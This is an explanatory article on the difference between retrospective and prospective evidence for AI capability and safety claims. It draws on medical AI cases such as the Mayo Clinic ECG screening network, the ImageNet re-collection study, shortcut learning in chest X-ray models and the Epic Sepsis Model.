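# Retrospective and prospective evidence for AI capability and safety claims

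## What is the difference between retrospective and prospective evidence?

In a retrospective evaluation, researchers run an artificial intelligence (AI) system on data collected before the test, such as a hospital's archived records or a fixed set of questions with known answers. In a prospective evaluation, they fix the system and the test plan first, then run the system on cases that arise afterwards. The distinction comes from medical research. It matters for AI because a system that does well on old data often does less well on new cases, or does just as well without making anyone better off. Retrospective tests are cheaper and quicker, so they usually come first, and sometimes researchers never run a prospective test.

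### One system, six kinds of test

A heart-screening program from the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, has gone through most of the tests an AI system can undergo. The program is a neural network that estimates whether a patient has a low ejection fraction, which means the heart's main chamber pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. It uses only an electrocardiogram (ECG), a cheap and routine ten-second recording of the heart's electrical activity. Cardiologists measure ejection fraction with an ultrasound scan (an echocardiogram), which costs too much to give to everyone.

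The simplest test would be a benchmark, a fixed and usually public set of items with known answers. It shows whether a model can do a standard task and how it ranks against others. Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues (2026) name two such ECG collections, EchoNext and MIMIC-IV-ECG, in *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*. The Mayo team used its own archive for its original model instead of a public dataset.

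Attia, Kapa and colleagues (2019), in *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram*, trained the network there on paired ECGs and scans from 44,959 patients and tested it on 52,870 others. It identified 86.3% of the patients whose ejection fraction was 35% or lower and correctly classified 85.7% of the rest as above that threshold. Archived data made it possible to test the network on real patients, in the mix that one hospital sees, but the training patients came from the same hospital.

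External validation tests a model on data from a place or period that played no part in building it. The Mayo network's results varied. In *External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction*, Attia, Tseng and colleagues (2021) ran it on 4,277 adults from the general population of two Russian cities. At the original cut-off, it caught 7 of the 26 people with the condition, or 26.9%. In *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, Carter, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested a later version on records from four US health systems outside Mayo, and it caught 84.5% of cases. The Russian volunteers were younger and healthier than hospital patients, an example of what statisticians call dataset shift.

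In a silent trial, the model runs on patients as they arrive, and the researchers hide its output from everyone who could act on it. Unlike a test on archived data, this shows whether the right data reach the model in usable form under working conditions. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a silent trial on 1,052 admissions over six months at London's Great Ormond Street Hospital, with predictions stored where no clinician could see them. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting kidney obstruction in infants. Its score fell from 0.90 to 0.50, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, then recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91 after its developers traced and corrected the causes. The Mayo program's closest equivalent is *Prospective validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm* (Attia, Kapa and colleagues,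 2019), which applied the network to every ECG that the clinic's laboratory interpreted in September 2018. The network caught 82.5% of cases, close to the archive result.

Only a randomised controlled trial (RCT) includes what people do with the output. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (Yao et al., 2021) reports a trial that randomly assigned 120 primary care teams either to see the AI's results or to work as usual. Among 22,641 adults, doctors newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 1.6% without the AI and 2.1% with it. In the AI group, only 49.6% of the patients flagged by the AI had the scan that could confirm the finding, a rate that could not have been measured by testing the AI alone.

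Monitoring begins after a model is released. *Real-world performance, long-term efficacy, and absence of bias* (Harmon, Carter et al., 2022) examined how the Mayo network performed over time and across groups of patients. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier et al., 2026) points out that a model can stay accurate but stop helping, for instance because clinicians no longer act on its alerts. Tracking patients' outcomes would reveal such a decline, but without a comparison group it cannot show that the tool caused it.

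Other writers propose much the same sequence. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* adds a step between the silent trial and the RCT, an early study of how clinicians use the tool. In the Mayo example, the figures from different stages don't measure the same thing, because the ejection fraction threshold changed. The original network screened for 35% or lower, the later device screened for 40% or lower, and the RCT counted new diagnoses at 50% or lower.

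### Four things that "prospective" can mean

Researchers call studies prospective for different reasons, so a reader who sees the word in a title may think the researchers did more than they actually did.

"Prospective" usually means that the cases did not exist when the researchers drew up the test, so the answers cannot have leaked into the model. It can also mean that the researchers fixed their hypotheses, cut-offs and outcomes in advance, and ideally published them (preregistration), so they could not pick the most favourable analysis later. A study can be prospective in either sense without being randomised, and it may measure the model's accuracy or some change in the world, such as more diagnoses or fewer deaths.

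A study can have some of these properties without the others. The study by Carter and colleagues is retrospective by timing, since the ECGs were already in hospital files. Yet the team locked the model and its cut-off beforehand, registered the study and set a pass mark of 80% that the device could have missed. *Point-of-care screening for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction using artificial intelligence* (Bachtiger, Petri and colleagues, 2022) is prospective by timing, since the team recruited 1,050 new patients in London to test a version of the Mayo network built into a stethoscope. They also registered their study, but they reported the model's accuracy at cut-offs chosen from those same patients' data, which tends to overstate accuracy.

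Even a randomised, preregistered trial may contain no new cases. Bean and colleagues (2026) had members of the public work through medical scenarios, either with or without a language model. Physicians had written the scenarios in advance, and nobody involved was ill. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the results in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*. The models alone identified the condition in 95% of cases, while people using them did so in 34%, no better than people without them. The trial is strong evidence about how people and models work together on written scenarios, but it did not measure anyone's health.

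| Study | Cases newer than the plan? | Analysis fixed in advance? | Randomised comparison? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carter and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Model's accuracy |
| Bachtiger and colleagues | Yes | In part | No | Model's accuracy |
| Bean and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | People's answers to written scenarios |
| Yao and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | New diagnoses in patients |

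Terms for the intermediate stages are also unsettled. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found wide variation in what researchers call a silent trial, and no formal guidance on how to run one.

### The measures

Suppose that 1,000 people have an ECG and 80 of them have a low ejection fraction. A model flags 68 of the 80, so its **sensitivity**, the share of cases that it flags, is 68/80, or 85%. It correctly clears 782 of the 920 people without the condition, so its **specificity**, the share of non-cases that it clears, is also 85%. The other 138 are false alarms, which bring the total flagged to 206. The **positive predictive value**, the share of flagged people who have the condition, is therefore 68/206, or 33%.

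If the same model screens 1,000 people of whom only 20 have the condition, and its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, it flags 17 of the 20 and 147 of the 980 others. The positive predictive value drops to 17/164, or about 10%. A tool that works in a cardiology clinic can therefore overwhelm a general practice with false alarms.

Sensitivity and specificity depend on where the user sets the cut-off, but the **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen case higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. In Russia, the Mayo network had an AUROC of 0.82, so it still ranked people fairly well. Its sensitivity was only 26.9% because the old cut-off was too high for this population. Lowering the cut-off raised sensitivity to 84.6%, but the network then flagged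 36% of everyone tested.

**Calibration** is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the people to whom it assigns a 30% risk will turn out to have the condition. A model can rank people well by risk and still be poorly calibrated, as in the Russian data. The cut-off was a predicted probability of 25.6%, so at least a quarter of the flagged people should have had a low ejection fraction, but Attia and colleagues found that only 5.9% did.

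Trials that compare groups often report a **risk ratio**, the risk of an outcome in one group divided by the risk in the other. In the Mayo RCT, the risk ratio was about 1.3 (2.1% divided by 1.6%). Ratios can make small differences look large, and the absolute gain in this trial was half a percentage point. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) pooled this trial with two others of similar tools and found a risk ratio of 1.36 and one extra diagnosis for every 204 people screened.

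Each figure is an estimate from a limited sample, and a 95% **confidence interval** gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. For the pooled ratio, the interval runs from 1.12 to 1.64. It excludes 1, which would mean no difference, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports a ratio of 0.94 for new heart failure diagnoses in a trial across 205 British practices, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.02. That result is consistent with no effect and rules out a large gain. Small samples give wide intervals even when the score is perfect. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* includes a study in which a model classified all 100 patients correctly,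 but only six of them had the condition. A model with a true sensitivity of 54% would detect all six about one time in forty.

**Statistical power** is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. When a study has low power, finding no significant difference is only weak evidence that there is none. Carter and colleagues wanted a 90% chance of showing that sensitivity exceeded 80% if the true sensitivity was 85%, which required 617 patients with the condition. They expected only 5% to 10% of patients to have it, so they drew 16,000 records.

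### Benchmarks and the claims people rest on them

A benchmark test is still retrospective when the model is new, because the questions and answers existed before the run, and often before the model. Some may therefore have been in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination. Developers can also test many versions on the same questions and keep the one that scores best. Hospital archives have similar problems, but far more people have had access to benchmarks.

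Even a clean benchmark may lack construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says that medical exam questions are popular because they are easy to obtain, but that they do not indicate how well even human doctors perform. Only 5% of the studies in one review of health care language models used real patient data. Better benchmarks would help up to a point. Raman and colleagues estimate that about half of the drop from 95% to 34% came from differences between the benchmark's tidy questions and real conversations, which a benchmark could imitate. The rest depended on what people did with the answers, which has to be measured in studies with people.

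How much this matters depends on the claim. Benchmarks suit capability claims ("the model can do X") fairly well, because an uncontaminated success is direct evidence. A failure is weaker evidence that the model can't do X, since a different prompt or better tools might have led to success.

A claim that using an AI system improves an outcome needs a comparison with people who did not use it. The improvement in what people achieve with access to the system, compared with the same or similar people without it, is usually called uplift. The claim also needs to specify which outcome improves. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), clinicians at a Kenyan clinic network who had an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. A later randomised trial in Kenya covered more than 9,600 patients. According to the University of Birmingham's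 *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the quality of decisions improved again, but patients' short-term outcomes did not change significantly. This evidence supports the claim that AI assistance improves clinicians' decisions, but does not yet show that it improves patients' recovery. Similarly, Bollmann and colleagues found no demonstrated effect of the Mayo program on hospital admissions or deaths.

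A safety claim, "it will not do Z, or does so rarely", is the hardest to support with a finite test because it limits how often Z happens across all the situations the system will meet. A system that does Z 1% of the time would still get through 300 independent trials without doing it about one time in twenty (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so 300 clean trials cannot exclude a rate of nearly 1%. Lowering that upper bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, and a system that does Z at that rate would still do it about 100 times a day if used a million times a day. These calculations also assume that the trials resemble the situations in which people will use the system.

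## Why do models score lower on new data?

Some of the drop comes from picking the model with the highest score, and would happen even if the new cases were just like the old ones. Suppose a team builds 20 models that each give the right answer 80% of the time, and tests them all on the same 500 cases. Each score will vary around 80% by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will on average score about 1.9 standard deviations above 80%, or roughly 83%. The team publishes 83%, runs the winner on 500 new cases and gets about 80%, even though the model and the difficulty of the cases are unchanged. The extra 3 points came from luck on the first 500 cases, which has no effect on the score on the new ones.

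On 10,000 cases the winner would score under 81%, because luck averages out. The effect also shrinks when the models tend to fail on the same cases, since no single model can then pull far ahead of the others by chance. But researchers don't need 20 finished models to run into it. Anyone who checks the test score while deciding when to stop training, where to put the cut-off or how to word a prompt is picking the luckiest of several options. The usual protection is to keep back a final set of cases and use it once. (Contamination can inflate the old score as well.)

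### ImageNet, collected twice

By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years tuning image classifiers against the same two public test sets, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10. If selection were the main problem, it should have greatly inflated these scores. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new versions of both test sets. For ImageNet, they returned to the photo site Flickr, collected pictures uploaded around the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to check the labels using the original instructions. This gave them 10,000 new photographs.

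Every model was less accurate on the new data, by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. That drop is too large to be explained by chance, which would move a score by only about one point with 10,000 photographs.

Recht and colleagues split the drop into an adaptivity gap, caused by tuning on the old test set, and a distribution gap, caused by differences between the old and new images. The two can't be separated for a single model, but they would produce different patterns across dozens of models. Newer models come after more years of tuning, so they should have lost the most if adaptivity caused the drop. Instead, the more accurate, generally newer models lost less. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The ImageNet ranking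 also hardly changed. The original leader came third, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, stayed in 64th place.

The remaining possible explanation was the images themselves. Recht and colleagues had recorded what share of workers picked each photograph as an example of its category, and built three versions of the new test from the same pool. On the version with the highest agreement (93% on average), models scored 2 points above their original results. They scored 3 points below on the version averaging 85% agreement and nearly 12 points below on the one averaging 73%. The team had checked the labels by hand in all three versions. An obscure rule for choosing among valid photographs therefore changed accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks since AlexNet.

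Oddly, the original photographs had an agreement rate of only 71%, so by this measure the hardest new version was no harder than the old test. Luck may again be part of the explanation, because some new photographs had as few as ten raters. A few generous votes will have let pictures into the new test that are harder than their agreement rate suggests.

The experiment can't rule out a kind of overfitting that lowers every model's score on new data by the same number of points. It also used test sets with thousands of images. Medical studies are often far smaller (the median study in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a 2022 review, had 460 patients in total), so selection could inflate their scores much more. Still, the result suggests that benchmark scores are a better guide to which of two models is stronger than to how often either will be right on new data.

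### Dataset shift

Statisticians describe a dataset by its joint distribution p(x, y), which is how often each combination of inputs x (say, an X-ray) and outcome y (pneumonia or no pneumonia) occurs. Dataset shift means that p(x, y) differs between the old data and the new. There are two ways to factor the joint distribution:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

Here p(y|x) is the probability of the outcome given the inputs, and p(x|y) is the probability of the inputs given the outcome. The types of shift differ in which factor changes.

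In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. For example, a hospital might buy a new scanner or start to see younger patients, but a given image still implies the same chance of disease. The model's score falls if the new inputs are of a kind it handles badly. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a European study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 centres. Models trained on images from one scanner manufacturer or scanning protocol lost an average of 0.05 AUROC on images from another.

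In prevalence shift, p(y) changes but p(x|y) stays the same. Sick patients look the same as before, but there are more or fewer of them. This changes the positive predictive value, as in the earlier ECG example. If sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 90%, a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 0.80/0.10, or 8. At a prevalence of 20%, the odds rise from 1 to 4 to 2 to 1, so the positive predictive value is 67%. At a prevalence of 2%, they rise from 1 to 49 to 8 to 49, so it is 14%. A paper that reports only sensitivity, specificity and AUROC would not show this change. Calibration also gets worse, because a model that gave correct probabilities at 20% prevalence will give probabilities that are much too high at 2%.

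Concept shift is a change in p(y|x) that comes from the relationship itself. If a hospital starts to count "possible pneumonia" as pneumonia, the same X-ray has a higher chance of carrying a positive label. (Prevalence shift also alters p(y|x), as the example shows, but only through the base rate, and a developer who knows the new base rate can correct for it.)

Moving a model between hospitals usually mixes these causes. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence multi-label deep learning model*, Olczak, Prijs and colleagues (2024) tested an ankle fracture classifier from Stockholm on images from Adelaide. Its AUROC for detecting a fracture was 0.95 on the Swedish images and 0.86 on the Australian ones. The Australian set had three times as many type A fractures and included follow-up images taken a week after the injury. The team had already tried to improve the model by adding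 2,664 fractures to its training data, focusing on type A, which raised the AUROC for that type in Adelaide from 0.62 to 0.74. However, they chose the extra training after seeing the Australian results, so the 0.74 is not fully independent.

### Shortcut learning

A model may also do well on old data for a reason unrelated to the disease. This is called shortcut learning. During training, the model picks up a feature that happens to correlate with the outcome in that dataset but is absent or means something else in other data.

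In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. A network trained on X-rays from both places reached an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

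Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. A rule that rates every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, has an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined data. Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both. Technicians place a metal marker on the patient to show left and right, and its style differs between hospitals, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital. Knowing the hospital doesn't help to rank patients within it, and the pneumonia network trained on both hospitals' data scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone.

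To show that the networks used the shortcut, Zech and colleagues drew samples of 20,000 patients, 5% of whom had pneumonia, and varied how the cases were split between Mount Sinai and NIH. When 5% of patients at each had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on these home hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the home score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641.

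In three of the five natural comparisons, networks did significantly worse on X-rays from hospitals outside their training data, although Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, too few to detect a small drop. Mount Sinai also labeled pneumonia more liberally, counting any X-ray on which the radiologist had mentioned it as a possibility. Prevalence alone had a large effect on some measures. The network trained only on NIH data ranked patients worse at Mount Sinai than at NIH (an AUROC of 0.695 against 0.750), yet its positive predictive value was 40% at Mount Sinai and 1.5% at NIH.

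During the COVID-19 pandemic, developers in a hurry took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so every quirk of the source matched the diagnosis perfectly. Joseph Janizek, a researcher at the University of Washington's Allen School, describes this as "worst-case confounding", which lets a system recognise datasets without learning anything about disease (Allen School, 2021). DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system from 408 positive images, many cropped from scientific publications, and a pool of about 112,000 negative images from the NIH. It did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain.

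DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the shortcuts by swapping the left-right markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose about a million-fold (an increase of 13.85 in log-odds). Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. They also considered whether concept shift explained the gap, because the published images probably showed visible signs of disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. When they relabelled the Spanish images so that only those with visible signs counted as positive, the gap remained.

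Better sources helped less than the team expected. Models trained on the Spanish data, where both groups of patients came from the same region, also failed on outside images. Even a good result on outside images doesn't prove that a model is free of shortcuts. A network can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray in any hospital, so if men are more often infected everywhere, a model could use sex as a stand-in for disease and still do well on images from other hospitals. How people assemble the data does seem to matter. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a 2023 follow-up, examined four COVID-19 collections for telltale differences in sharpness and contrast. It found them only in the collection that computer scientists had put together, and not in the three that medical professionals had curated.

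### Infrastructure shift

A model may receive different data even when the patients, scanners and labels stay the same, because a hospital's archive is not an exact copy of what its computers held at the time. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) measured how this affects a model's performance. Their model makes a daily estimate of each patient's risk of developing an infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea and spreads on wards, at the University of Michigan's hospital. It is a logistic regression with 8,070 yes-or-no inputs, such as drugs, laboratory results and ward locations. The team trained it on 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017.

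The training data came from a research warehouse, which receives records between a day and a week after staff enter them and after several rounds of cleaning. A model that runs every day can't wait that long, so the team built a second pipeline that drew on the live record system with a delay of less than eight hours. They tested the model on warehouse data for July 2019 to June 2020 (25,341 stays), then ran it live from July 2020 to June 2021 (26,864 stays). The live run was a silent trial, so the scores could not affect who became infected.

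The AUROC fell from 0.778 to 0.767. The Brier score rose from 0.163 to 0.189. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for an infection, 0 for none), so lower is better. The positive predictive value at the chosen cut-off fell from 3.6% to 2.6%.

Both the year and the pipeline had changed between the two tests. To separate their effects, Ötles and colleagues waited until the warehouse held the records of the second year's stays, then extracted them again through the warehouse.

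| | 2019–20, warehouse | 2020–21, warehouse | 2020–21, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.767 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.163 | 0.186 | 0.189 |

The first two columns differ only in the year, so the difference between them is temporal shift. The last two cover the same patients and differ only in the pipeline, so the difference between them is infrastructure shift. The change of year raised the AUROC by 0.005 and the change of pipeline lowered it by 0.016, for a total loss of 0.011. Most of the deterioration in the Brier score came from the change of year, which accounts for 0.023, compared with 0.003 for the pipeline.

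The paper's abstract attributes the gap mainly to infrastructure, but that is true only of the AUROC, and the evidence that the AUROC dropped is thin. With 157 infections in the first year and 188 in the second, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC gap runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so there may have been no drop. The change in the Brier score is clearer, but both values are poor. Giving every patient the average risk of 0.7% would have produced a much better score, about 0.007. The model ranked patients fairly well, but its scores were far too high to serve as probabilities.

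The search for causes may be the most useful part of the study. Of the 8,070 inputs, 77% differed between the pipelines for at least one patient on one day, and 20% differed in more than 1% of cases. Using data from the first half of the live year, the team replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the warehouse version. Replacing the history of earlier medications raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787, much more than replacing any other group. Some discrepancies were mistakes, such as ward codes that the two pipelines processed differently. Others came from the way hospitals keep records. Doctors cancel or change drug orders after entering them, and the flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal can arrive up to a day after the result. The warehouse holds the corrected version, which did not exist when the model made its predictions. To avoid the problem with drug orders, the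 team used records of drugs that nurses had given, which arrive later but rarely change.

A much smaller technical detail lowered the AUROC of the kidney model in *The silent trial* from 0.90 to 0.50. At its cut-off, the model flagged every kidney as obstructed, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was zero. The developers had plausible explanations, since the new patients were younger (35 weeks on average instead of 61) and the balance of left and right kidneys was different. But when they gave the model age and kidney side as extra inputs, the AUROC only rose to 0.51.

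The score dropped because the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEGs, with no other change, raised the AUROC to 0.84. The developers then retrained the model on both sets of patients and ran a second silent trial, in which the image-only version scored 0.92. This second gain combines the effects of the file fix and the extra training data. The cut-off also remained a problem. The image-only model still cleared only 26% of the healthy kidneys after the file fix, and 52% in the second trial.

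Both patient populations had changed in this case, and anyone who attributed the lower scores to that change would have missed the fault. Testing on archived images couldn't have revealed it, because those images all had the same format.

A model's ability to rank patients by risk can change little over time. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) followed models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, through the pandemic and up to 2021. It found no significant change in AUROC from year to year, although calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis. In the team's earlier work, the average AUROC was 94.8% on archived data and 94.2% in live use. Most of the team worked for Dedalus, a health software company, so independent confirmation would be useful. But Ötles and colleagues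 also saw steady ranking and shifting calibration between their two years.

### The size of the drop

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compares the performance of 86 algorithms on data from the original source and on outside data. Of these, 70 (81%) performed worse on the outside data. On a scale from 0 to 1, performance fell by at least 0.05 for 42 of the 86 (49%) and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%).

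By chance alone, about half of the algorithms would have done worse, so 81% is strong evidence of a real effect. Half of them lost less than 0.05 or nothing, so the result doesn't show that most algorithms fail badly on new data. Similarly, in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, performance fell by 6% on average across 77 comparisons, ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss. Yu and colleagues found no study feature that predicted the size of the drop, so a developer can't tell in advance how much an algorithm will lose. The true losses may also be larger than these reviews suggest, because researchers may be less willing to publish failures. Products in wide use can have the same problem, as the Epic Sepsis Model did.

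Newer reviews show the same spread. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, a meta-analysis from September 2026, gives a pooled sensitivity of 92% for 20 studies with only internal tests and 90% for nine studies with external ones. For the external studies, the 95% prediction interval, where the result of a further study should fall, runs from 32% to 99%. The two groups of studies tested different models, so comparing them doesn't show how any one model's sensitivity changed on new data.

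*Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, a review from the same month, does list results for individual models. A brain-scan model's accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at an Indian hospital. A voice model's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on recordings from other groups of speakers, and a movement and handwriting model's balanced accuracy fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% on languages absent from its training data. These two large drops may reflect how much speech and writing vary between languages for reasons unrelated to the disease.

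Systems built on large language models also score lower on new data. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of several cooperating language-model agents that searches doctors' notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. Its reported F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one figure between 0 and 1, was 0.92 for detecting current side effects in 263 archived notes. In a three-month silent trial on 884 new notes, it was 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The trial score also covers whether the system correctly recorded the suspected cause and the doctor's certainty, but the system had scored at least 0.92 on those tasks too in the archived notes.

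Gallifant and colleagues attribute the decline to changes in how doctors write their notes and in the mix of cases. The mix alone could have a large effect, because F1 depends on the share of notes that describe a side effect. A system with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% has an F1 score of 0.92 if half of the notes describe one and 0.77 if one in ten does, even though its error rates on both kinds of note are the same. Selection may also have contributed, because the team compared many combinations of models and designs on the same 263 notes and reported the best one. However, some of the alternatives trailed by far more than luck could explain. A version that ran each step once instead of three times scored 0.78.

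## What happened when medical AI was tested in live care?

Hospitals often adopt an AI system based on its developer's figures, years before independent results are available. Of the four well-known systems covered in this section, one performed far worse than its developer had reported, although a revised version did not. Two did about as well as earlier studies suggested, at least in accuracy. The fourth had different results in trials than in routine use.

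### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs, and it contributes to about a third of deaths in US hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before doctors notice the signs. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores every inpatient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 to 20 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

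In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, where its AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's cut-off, the model flagged 18% of stays but caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Doctors were already treating many of the sepsis patients it flagged. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

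Singh explains the gap in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had counted a case as sepsis if the hospital billed it as sepsis, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies. Singh thinks Epic's analysis answered a less useful question, not that it was wrong. So the drop from 0.76–0.83 to 0.63 reflects a change in what counted as a successful prediction as well as a change of hospital.

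The timing of the predictions matters even more. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) scored the same model on the same 77,582 Michigan hospital stays in three ways.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
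| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model's inputs include antibiotics, and in 85% of the sepsis cases doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The model could therefore score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis, which Kamran and colleagues call label leakage. An alert that depends on the doctor's suspicion comes too late to help. The model also has less data early in a stay, which may explain part of the fall to 0.47.

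An Epic spokesperson disputed the practical conclusion, saying that other organisations had used the model in different workflows and published positive effects on patients' outcomes (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Becker's Hospital Review). That is possible, because even a mediocre alert can speed up treatment if staff respond to it well. Accuracy studies can't confirm or rule out such effects.

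In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses decision trees and can be tuned on each health system's own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed this version through 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, starting when each system switched to it. Its AUROC was 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 at the four systems, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests. The original model, which kept running silently on the same patients, had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84.

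This time the developer's figure was accurate, but most alerts were still false. With the cut-off set to catch 60% of cases at each site, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. The cut-off that caught 60% of cases ranged from a score of 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's cut-off could miss many more cases or get far more alerts than it expected.

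There are two reasons to be cautious about the high AUROCs. First, Epic advises hospitals to disregard first-hour scores for patients who have no blood count yet, so the study excluded anyone who developed sepsis in that window, which was 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Second, doctors could see the alerts. If an alert leads a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient is more likely to meet the study's definition of sepsis, and the alert looks correct. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed the same after the switch, which is evidence against a large effect of this kind, but the old model's alerts could already have been raising the earlier rates.

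As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if it isn't treated early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and about 200 retina specialists. Nurses in local clinics photograph patients' eyes, and a specialist reviews the images later. Google developed a deep learning system that could grade the images on the spot. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared such an algorithm with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. All of the images were clear enough to grade.

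In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. When a photograph was too dark or blurred, the system gave no grade, and the nurse had to try again or refer the patient regardless of the state of their eyes. An archive that contains only gradable images can't show how often this happens or how much work it causes. The clinics still had something to gain from the system, because nurses had been making the first assessment themselves and their ability to recognise the eye disease varied a lot.

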